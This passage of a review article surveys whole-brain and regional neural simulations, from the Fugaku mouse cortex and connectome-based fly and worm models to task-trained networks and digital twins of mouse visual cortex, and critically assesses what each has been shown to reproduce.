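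The Fugaku model covers far more tissue. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions, while the title of the conference paper by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues gives 9 million neurons. Cell properties came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the plan for connecting regions from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* notes that no cell-by-cell wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain exists. The atlas shows how strongly areas connect but not which neurons connect to each other, so the modelers had to generate most of the 26 billion synapses from rules.

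Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but the neurons still lack full dendritic detail. The simulation program, Neulite, uses the Allen database's "perisomatic" neurons, which have voltage-sensitive channels only around the cell body and dendrites that conduct signals passively. The model therefore captures how a dendrite's shape weakens and delays a signal, but not how the dendrite's own active channels affect it. Blue Brain's model has fewer neurons, but their dendrites are more detailed, and the modellers fitted them to recordings from dendrites as well as cell bodies.

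On the full machine, one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier simulator, C2, that ran a mouse-scale cortex of 8 million neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, on 4,096 processors. The Fugaku simulation improved on this by giving a similar number of neurons realistic shapes while still running at a practical speed.

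Neither the university's release nor GeekWire's report names a biological test that the model has passed. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the model at rest, and Arkhipov said that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Without that input, the model cannot yet be given the tests used on the Allen Institute's visual cortex model in 2020. Arkhipov said the result shows technical feasibility and warned that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be inaccurate or incomplete.

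He also said that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons, more than 600 times as many, could fit on Fugaku, but he didn't estimate how fast the simulation would run. He added that biologically realistic models would need many more experiments and much more model building.

### Human-scale models built from brain scans

Fudan University's human-scale simulation has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model, but they are point neurons. Lu, Zeng and colleagues started the project in 2018 with support from Shanghai's government and published the work in *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (2024). In *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, the project's leader called this kind of simulation an alternative way to reach general AI.

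This model uses medical scans instead of measured cells. The team divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across and used structural MRI to decide how many neurons to put in each. They took the probability of a connection between any two cubes from diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres. They used PET scans to set the share of connections that leave their own area, which ranges from about 29 percent in the cortex to 13 percent in the cerebellum. Neurons received an average of 1,000 synapses each in the cortex and nearby structures, and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem.

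A scan divides a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres into about 44,000 cubes, each holding about 2 million neurons on average. It doesn't show how the neurons within a cube differ or which of them connect to one another. A model with a tenth as many neurons per cube could therefore use the same biological data with less computation. Simulating all 2 million separately may still help researchers study how the size of a network affects its behaviour.

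The Fudan team tested the model against functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity. They first used a smaller network of 200 million neurons to estimate general settings for synaptic conductances. They then refined those settings until the large model's simulated blood-flow signal resembled that of a person evaluating images. The fitted signal correlated with the real one at above 0.98 in the regions that received input and at 0.75 across the cortex. When the researchers trained the model to predict how participants rated the emotional content of the images, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.655.

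These correlations show that the model can follow activity averaged over very large groups of cells, but not that its individual neurons are right. Many arrangements of 2 million cells could produce the same average, and the researchers had already tuned the model to match blood flow. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes one check at the level of neurons. The researchers inserted a small test network into the large one and compared its activity with that of the same network run on ordinary processors. This checks the program for errors but doesn't test whether the network resembles a brain.

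A simulation can have a very large number of synapses and still contain little biological information. The newer *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 86 billion point neurons with 100 trillion synapses, twice as many synapses as the Fudan model, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program draws synaptic strengths and delays from normal distributions. It also chooses connections randomly, so instead of storing the synapses, it can save the starting number for a random-number generator and recreate a neuron's synapses whenever that neuron fires. In a test covering 0.78 percent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original.

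The same method would not work for a measured brain, because a starting number could not regenerate the results of development and learning. The authors left out plasticity because they judged that biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. As a demonstration, they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings and described the epileptic activity as more irregular. This is a reasonable first look, but much weaker than the Allen model's comparison with recordings from individual neurons.

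### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005, said in a 2009 TED talk that researchers could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he helped to lead, as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about 1 billion euros over a decade. The project's goal was to extend Blue Brain's approach from a piece of rat cortex to the whole human brain.

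Markram argued for starting early because neuroscientists produce a huge number of separate findings that nobody puts together. Building a model forces researchers to combine them, exposes gaps in the data, and may let researchers predict some missing values from the known ones. His critics thought the gaps were too large for this to work. A model with so many unmeasured parameters might reproduce brain activity without explaining it, and the money could fund experiments instead.

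The dispute became public in July 2014, when more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission. Hundreds more signed later. The signatories argued that the project was too narrow, badly governed and likely to fail. They particularly objected to its leaders' decision to drop cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain supports thought and behaviour) from the core plan. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the partner projects meant to supply part of the funding.

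The project's leaders replied that its main purpose was to build computing tools and shared platforms for neuroscience, that other programmes already paid for most experiments, and that cognitive neuroscience could continue through the partner projects. This was a fair defence of a research infrastructure programme, but such a programme was much more modest than the simulated human brain that had attracted public attention. A mediation committee sided largely with the critics in March 2015. The project then replaced the three-person executive committee that included Markram and gave cognitive neuroscience a larger role.

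The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a detailed simulation of a human brain. The Fudan project's leader names The Virtual Brain as one of the Human Brain Project's most successful results. This software, developed under Viktor Jirsa, uses one set of equations for the average activity of each region instead of modelling separate neurons. Jirsa's team tested it in a clinical trial for epilepsy at many French hospitals. The Fudan leader calls the results very positive, but he is a former colleague of Jirsa's and is not neutral. The Human Brain Project's data and software platforms continue under the name EBRAINS.

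Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and former members set up the Open Brain Institute to keep its models available. Blue Brain's largest published cortex model has about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The project did produce a working procedure for building detailed tissue models, along with open software and data. Zanichelli and colleagues say its methods substantially informed the mouse models that followed.

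## Building a simulation from a complete wiring diagram

Modellers of mammalian cortex have to generate most of the wiring from rules, but for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers have traced nearly every connection. They preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a table of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

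### From synapse counts to a running model

To turn this table into a running model, modellers give each connection a weight, usually the product of three numbers:

$$w_{ji} = s_j\,n_{ji}\,W$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, counted in the images. The sign $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its targets and $-1$ if it inhibits them. $W$ is the effect of a single synapse. The images don't show it, so modellers have to choose or fit it.

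The sign depends on which transmitter the neuron releases. Electron microscopy doesn't label transmitters, so a machine-learning program predicts one for each synapse. In the fly brain, it assigns acetylcholine, which excites, to about 55 percent of neurons and GABA or glutamate to another 38 percent. Modellers usually treat both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory, although glutamate can excite some fly neurons. The remaining 7 percent are assigned dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose effects are poorly described by a plus or minus sign.

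Each neuron also needs an equation with its own constants, such as how fast its voltage leaks away. Modellers can give every cell the same published values, or they can leave the values free and adjust them until the network performs some task. Other influences on brain activity are missing from the map altogether:

- **Receptors.** Two connections with equal synapse counts can differ in strength and speed.
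- **Gap junctions.** These direct electrical links between cells are invisible in the fly images and incomplete in many worm maps.
- **Neuropeptides and neuromodulators.** Many of these chemicals act on cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them.
- **Baseline activity and internal state.** A connectome doesn't show which neurons fire at rest, or whether the animal was hungry.
- **Learning rules.** A single map doesn't show how synapses change with experience.

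### A fly brain made of identical neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models all 127,400 proofread neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female fly's brain, as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with the same values for every cell. When neuron $j$ fires, the synaptic input to neuron $i$ jumps by $w_{ji}$ after 1.8 milliseconds and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The voltage drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and the neuron fires at −45 millivolts. These values came from earlier fly research.

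$W$ was the only free parameter. The team set it to 0.275 millivolts so that a motor neuron called MN9 fired at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fired at 100 Hz. With these values, a single incoming spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once. Otherwise, several spikes have to arrive close together.

The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis that a fly extends to feed, so researchers can check predictions about MN9 by watching the fly. They made chosen neurons fire in the model and recorded which others fired in response. They then compared the results with experiments on living flies. In many of these experiments, they had used light to switch the same cell types on or off.

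| Prediction about feeding | Correct |
|---|---|
| 10 cell types known to respond to sugar will do so | 10 of 10 |
| Each of those types can trigger MN9 by itself | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing the 5 types that sugar feeding requires will weaken MN9's response by over 20 percent | 3 of 5 |
| Which of 106 cell types lift the rostrum when activated | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing these types will reduce the response to water | 5 of 6 |
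| Silencing these other types will not | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, including some about grooming, 91 percent were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's predictive skill, because most of the predictions come from the 106-type screen. In that screen, 92 of the cell types don't lift the rostrum, so always predicting "no movement" would be right 87 percent of the time. The model did better, finding 10 of the 14 types that do lift the rostrum, with one false alarm. On the 58 predictions outside the screen, it was right 84 percent of the time.

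The best evidence comes from predictions that surprised the researchers. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. In real flies, activating the Ir94e neurons likewise reduced the response to dilute sugar but did not stop flies from responding to concentrated sugar, while activating bitter-sensing neurons did.

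The grooming circuit was a further test of the model because it shares almost nothing with the feeding circuit the team had used to set $W$. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Based on these counts alone, both groups should drive aBN1. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons explain the difference, but nobody had yet silenced them in a fly to test this.

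The team also shuffled the connection weights. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions, so the feeding result depends on the fly's wiring and would not come from just any large network.

Some of the errors come from what the map lacks. Every model neuron is silent until it receives input, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed to predict the importance of a type called Usnea. Blocking a gene needed to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea, made flies feed as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

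Changing $W$ by 30 percent in either direction left accuracy at 85 to 88 percent. The signs of the connections, excitatory or inhibitory, mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer had a suppressive effect, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1 to 16 percent. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute firing rates and prefer to compare conditions. Their tests cover short paths from a sense organ to a movement. The model's synapses are fixed, as they are in most large models.

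### A visual system trained to detect motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) fitted the unknown values instead. It modelled the motion pathways behind one eye, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring is partly idealised, because the team combined local reconstructions into one standard circuit and repeated it across 721 columns, which correspond to the units of the fly's compound eye.

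Many neurons in this part of the brain don't spike, so each model neuron has a continuously varying voltage and passes on a signal whenever that voltage is above a threshold. All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share a sign and a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 free parameters, whereas a network without a connectome would have needed well over a million.

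To set them, the researchers trained the network on video clips to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in the image. A small second network converted the model neurons' activity into that estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the model neurons had to detect the motion. Training used no recordings of neural activity, so the team could test the model against published recordings from 26 studies.

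They trained 50 copies from different starting points and focused on the ten that estimated motion best. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to increasing or decreasing light. The median prediction of the ten copies was right for all 32, and the best copy was right for 30. The models also reproduced the fly's main motion detectors. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, while the cells that feed them had no preferred direction, as in the animal. In a more detailed test with small flashes, the models were wrong about Tm4, one of the inputs to T5.

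The motion detectors appeared in the correct cell types, which is more informative than their appearing at all, since the network was trained to detect motion. The researchers removed constraints one at a time to see what each contributed. Models with the real wiring and connection signs but random cell properties still predicted preferences for light or dark accurately, but not direction selectivity. Models that were trained but had only coarse information about which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. The light and dark pathways therefore come largely from the wiring, and motion detection needs both the wiring and training on the task.

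Even together, these constraints allow more than one answer. In some of the 50 copies, T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies. In others they preferred downward motion, and in a third group they had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, but its 5.297 was only slightly below the downward group's 5.316. In the downward group, two of the cell types that feed T4c also had their light and dark preferences swapped. One measurement of T4c in a fly would therefore rule out the wrong models and also settle which of these input types prefers light and which prefers dark.

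Lappalainen and colleagues expect the method to work best where each neuron connects to few others. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They hid the connection strengths and tried to recover each unit's activity from the wiring and the task. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they added rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. Synapse counts provide such estimates, though only relative ones.

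A project that hopes to borrow the brain's methods can learn more from this model than from Shiu's, because it shows how particular cells contribute to a computation that engineers also need. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for in order to choose a training task, and nobody could choose one as confidently for most brain regions.

### The roundworm's warning

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the *C. elegans* nervous system in 1986, after about 15 years of work. The worm has 302 neurons in the usual count, and the original map listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. An ordinary computer can simulate a network of that size. Yet after 40 years no model reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes following chemical and temperature gradients, sleeping, and learning which smells mean food.

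Part of the problem is the map itself, which White's team assembled from five worms, including a larva and a male. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Cell properties are a larger gap. Experimenters have measured only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so modellers fill in the rest with data from other species.

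The most direct evidence that wiring is not enough comes from a 2023 experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because some of them travel outside synapses. Neuropeptides can carry signals this way. The worm makes over 300 of them, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

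OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole worm. Sarma and colleagues' 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes how the project connects a neural network simulator, c302, to a simulated body called Sibernetic that moves through fluid or gel. The simulated worm could crawl, but at that stage signals went only from neurons to body, so the neurons could not respond to anything the body touched.

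BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes this loop. The virtual worm senses a gradient of food, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. It moves towards the food in a realistic zigzag. The neurons are far more detailed than those in either fly model, with compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in the network. However, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a news release from the developers' institution, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system.

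The connectome determines less of BAAIWorm than this detail suggests. The team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until correlations between neurons matched recordings from worms, but it didn't require each synapse to be excitatory or inhibitory as its transmitter implies. When the researchers deleted synapses or gap junctions from the model, it could no longer move forward normally. This shows that the model's movement depends on its network, but the test didn't compare the model with worms that have lost the same connections. BAAIWorm has reproduced one behaviour, and its senses are simplified.

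Other researchers have ignored the wiring and learned from recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict how a recording continues. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Extrapolating from these results suggests that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require data from around 8,400 worms. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating neurons to measure what each one does with its inputs, which the connectome doesn't show. The experiments would take thousands of hours.

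### Fly brains in virtual bodies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of it controlling a simulated body. The brain was based on Shiu's model. The body came from NeuroMechFly v2, a fly simulator developed in Lausanne, and ran in the MuJoCo physics engine. Human Progress reprinted a claim of 95 percent accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure is for Shiu's original model, which had no body. It matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in Shiu's screen.

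The brain model computes which neurons fire when sensory neurons fire. An interface has to turn the virtual world into sensory signals and the model's output into movement. How much the interface adds depends on the behaviour. For feeding, the connectome includes the motor neuron, MN9. For antennal grooming, it reaches only the neurons that send the command to the body. FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. The brain model could therefore at most start, stop or steer walking, and software outside the connectome must have produced the steps.

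Such software can make a virtual fly walk without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to imitate real flies. A realistic gait is therefore not evidence that the brain model works.

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point more sharply two weeks after Eon's announcement. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a worm's connectome controls a fly's body. The group randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The connectome contributed only varied, changing activity,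 and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have done as well.

The video therefore can't settle whether Eon's fly brain contributes to the behavior. It may, since feeding and grooming rest on circuits that Shiu's team had tested in flies. Eon could repeat Shiu's shuffling test with the body attached and the interface unchanged. If the fly still walked, groomed and fed with scrambled wiring, the behavior would be coming from the interface. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that the code for the brain model was public but the code for its connection to the body was not. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that followed the video, calls the fly a work in progress.

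On 3 September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a newer map, the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with the brain, the nerve cord and the connections through the neck all intact. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Google made the map with the Janelia research campus and other partners. The map contains 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and proofreading it took 44 person-years. Anyone can download the data. Modellers can now trace a signal's path from the eye through the brain to the neurons that drive the legs and wings, but they still have to add equations for the neurons before they can simulate it.

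Two days later, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly based on this map flying around a glass box in the video game Minecraft. He had built it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) wrote in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that the simulated neurons directly determined every turn. The article explains that such a project needs rules for how neurons fire, how the game's light and blocks become visual signals, and how spikes become movement, but it doesn't give Smith's rules. As of 6 September, he had not released the code he had promised. Without the code, nobody else can tell whether the fly turns because of its visual circuits or because of how Smith converted spikes into movement.

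An AI model can now do the programming for a whole-brain emulation in days, but Smith's speed also depended on a decade of mapping, and coding cannot supply the cell properties and neuropeptides that the map leaves out. 新智元's conclusion that whole-brain emulation is becoming a project for individuals is therefore true only of the programming. The same article describes another dataset that could help more with the missing information, a connectome of a larval zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons, aligned with a recording of the same fish's brain activity. Modellers who build a network from that map can compare its activity with the recorded activity of the same neurons.

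## Training a network to behave like a region

Other researchers don't copy a region's wiring and start instead from how its neurons respond. They train an artificial neural network until its units respond like those neurons. Some train the network on a task that the region probably performs, such as recognising objects, and then compare it with neural recordings. Others train it directly on the recordings to produce a digital twin, a network that predicts how particular neurons in a particular animal will respond.

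### Networks trained on a task

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. Its neurons respond to complicated features, and early models predicted their responses poorly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of faces, chairs, boats and other objects, shown at varying sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds. The team then ran the same images through thousands of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image in successive layers.

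Each network got two scores. One was how accurately a simple classifier could sort the objects into eight categories from the network's output. The other was how well that output predicted the recordings. To make the predictions, the researchers combined the network's units into a synthetic neuron for each recording site $i$:

$$\hat r_i(s) = b_i + \sum_k w_{ik}\,f_k(s)$$

Here $f_k(s)$ is the response of unit $k$ to image $s$. The researchers fitted the weights $w_{ik}$ and the constant $b_i$ on some of the images and tested the prediction $\hat r_i$ on the others.

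Networks that sorted objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks selected for sorting. Networks selected for sorting predicted IT as well as networks selected directly for their fit to IT. The team then built a deeper network, tuned on entirely different objects, and it sorted the test images as accurately as a classifier reading the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT (the variation that is not noise), nearly twice the best earlier score. Its middle layers predicted V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of every object's category predicted IT less well, so the network had captured more than the categories.

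In 2018, Kell, Yamins and colleagues applied the same method to human hearing in *A task-optimized neural network replicates human auditory behavior, predicts brain responses*. They trained a network on two-second clips with background noise. It had to identify which of 587 words was in the middle of a speech clip, or which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. The design they chose had seven shared layers, followed by separate branches for speech and music. The network was about as accurate as human listeners, and the kinds of noise that made words hard for people also made them hard for the network.

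The team then compared the network with fMRI scans of people who listened to 165 natural sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. After correction for noise, the network explained 69.9 percent of the variance in auditory cortex, while the standard model based on sound filters explained 55.1 percent. The network's intermediate layers best fitted primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and its later layers best fitted the surrounding areas.

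Some of the match between a network's layers and brain regions has causes other than the layers simulating those regions. Kell's team found that a copy of the network with random weights still explained a substantial share of the variance, though less than the sound filters did. The fitting step contributes too. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared several network designs with human IT. Training on object recognition raised the explained variance by 57 percent, and reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124 percent. After both steps, every design did equally well, so the score could not be used to tell which design was most like the brain.

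The order of the layers is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1, but the two areas matched the same layer when the network was trained to find edges or vanishing points. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI from V1 to V4 and found that accurate prediction does not require a hierarchy.

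Comparing tasks can still help researchers find out what a region is for, but only if somebody has thought of the right task. *STSBench* describes how Patrick Mineault and colleagues did this for the dorsal stream, a second chain of visual areas. They compared networks trained to recognise actions with networks trained to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating the viewer's movement.

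### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Training on recordings avoids having to guess the task. It has worked particularly well in mice, where, as *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* notes, one study found little benefit in starting from networks trained on ordinary vision tasks. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. Each mouse had its head held still, could walk on a treadmill and watched videos while a microscope tracked calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. Their network has four modules:

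- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position.
- The modulation module turns running and pupil size into an estimate of the mouse's state.
- The core, which does most of the computation, turns the video and the mouse's state into a set of visual features.
- The readout gives each neuron a position in the image and 512 weights. The neuron's predicted response comes from the weighted sum of the core's features at that position.

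The team trained a single core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of video responses from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse. For comparison, they also trained a complete network for each new mouse, using only that mouse's data.

They scored accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the neurons' noise. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of recording was enough for a median score above 0.65 on new natural videos in every mouse, while networks trained on one mouse needed more than an hour. At a score of 0.65, the twin accounts for only roughly 42 percent of the explainable variance in a typical neuron's responses.

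The twins also predicted responses to kinds of image not included in their training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving dots and moving noise. For the striped patches, training on 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to natural video brought the median score above 0.55. Networks without the shared core again needed more than an hour. This is a substantial improvement over earlier models trained on natural videos, which had struggled with artificial patterns.

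The team showed the same patterns to three mice and their twins to see whether the twins reproduced the preferences of single neurons. The preferred orientation differed between mouse and twin by a median of 4 degrees among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, and by 7 degrees with a looser cut-off that included 43 percent of the neurons.

The team also built a twin of the mouse studied by MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Although the twin had no anatomical data to learn from, a simple classifier could use a neuron's 512 readout weights to identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For 11 cell types, accuracy was 32 percent, compared with 9 percent for guessing. The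 weights improved the cell-type predictions even when the researchers also gave the classifier each neuron's depth. They checked this because the cell types lie at different depths and image quality changes with depth, so the weights might only have reflected how deep a neuron was.

In companion work, the readout weights also predicted which neurons connect, beyond what the closeness of their axons and dendrites could explain. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* suggests that this is likely because neurons that respond similarly to videos tend to connect, both within and between areas. This is evidence against choosing connections mainly by closeness, as the Blue Brain models of rat cortex do. Their builders could add similarity of response as another rule if they had measurements of it for the tissue they model.

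*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, April 2026) is a larger successor that used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. Its network can predict neurons' activity from a video, from the previous second of activity, or from other neurons active at the same time. It can also predict the mouse's running and pupil movements from neural activity. On the main tracks of two public competitions, it scored 0.37 and 0.33, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the winners. These scores are single-trial correlations without a correction for noise, so they cannot be compared with Wang's.

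Willeke's team also varied the size of the network and the amount of data. Predictions of neural activity improved as the network grew to 80 million parameters but barely improved beyond that, while adding recordings kept helping. They conclude that these models are limited more by data than by computing power, and they cite earlier work in which the fit to neurons levelled off as networks grew. More varied recordings may therefore improve the models more than a bigger network would.

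### Experiments on a twin

Researchers can show a twin far more images than any animal would sit through. One use is to search for the image that most excites a chosen neuron. A program starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would change the neuron's predicted response, and adjusts the image $x$ slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat r_i(x)$$

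The size of each step is $\eta$, and $\nabla_x$ collects the effects of all the pixels. After every step the program resets the contrast, so that it cannot raise the predicted response just by increasing it. When the predicted response stops rising, the researchers show the finished image to the same animal and check whether the real neuron responds more strongly to it than to other images. Neuroscientists call this cycle an inception loop.

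The check in the animal is essential because the program searches for images with extreme predicted responses, and such a prediction can come from a large error in the twin as easily as from an image that truly excites the neuron. An error that hardly affects the average score on natural videos could ruin the search.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that, for many V1 neurons, the part of the image that matters divides into an area where the pattern has to stay the same and an area where it can vary. To find out how fine a pattern each area prefers, the researchers pasted 10,000 random pieces of photographs into one area, kept the other as it was in the image that most excited the neuron, and had a model predict the responses. Showing a mouse that many images, at the rate Willeke's mice saw still images, would take more than two hours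 for one area of one neuron. The researchers repeated the analysis on the MICrONS twin and validated their results with closed-loop experiments.

Mapping the wiring of the MICrONS mouse destroyed its brain, so researchers can now test its neurons with new images only in a digital twin. They can relate the results to the connectome, but they cannot check them in that animal and have to rely on how well similar twins have predicted neural responses in living mice.

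### Whether a twin simulates the region

The best reason to count a twin as a simulation of a region is that it predicts the activity of each recorded neuron, and researchers can test those predictions on images not used in training. No cell in the Blue Brain and Allen Institute models stands for a particular recorded neuron, so their builders compare averages and distributions. If simulating a region means matching its outputs, a twin does this better than most models built from anatomy. But the outputs are limited, because Wang's team recorded only excitatory neurons, and only six or seven times a second, which is too slow to show the timing of spikes.

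An emulation also has to reproduce the causes of those outputs, which twins do much less well. In Wang's network, a neuron is a position and a list of weights at the end of the computation. These neurons send no signals to one another, so silencing a thousand of them would not change how the others respond, whereas in a mouse many would respond differently. The core contains units that affect one another, but it has no separate parts for V1 and the other five areas.

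OmniMouse can take some neurons' activity as input when it predicts others, but this doesn't show whether those neurons affect each other. If two neurons receive the same signal, their activity rises and falls together even if neither affects the other. A network trained on passive recordings can then use one to predict the other just as well as if they were connected. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want data from experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons. They write that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters.

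In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented moving patterns to Wang's network and compared its units with neurons in the mouse's retina and V1. The recurrent stage, which carries information from one moment to the next, was most like V1, averaging 0.53 across four measures of similarity. The earlier layers they measured scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Many units in those layers stayed active throughout every pattern, which no cells in the retina do. Bertram and colleagues call the network a "partial digital twin".

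Networks can also make similar predictions with different internal workings. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight network designs on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. Two of the designs predicted the recordings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when each network's internal features were used to tell apart eight orientations of a striped pattern, one network was right 78 percent of the time and the other 61 percent. Prediction accuracy still constrains the internal features to some extent. Across the eight designs, those that predicted V1 better also tended to do better on this test and on one for detecting faint patterns.

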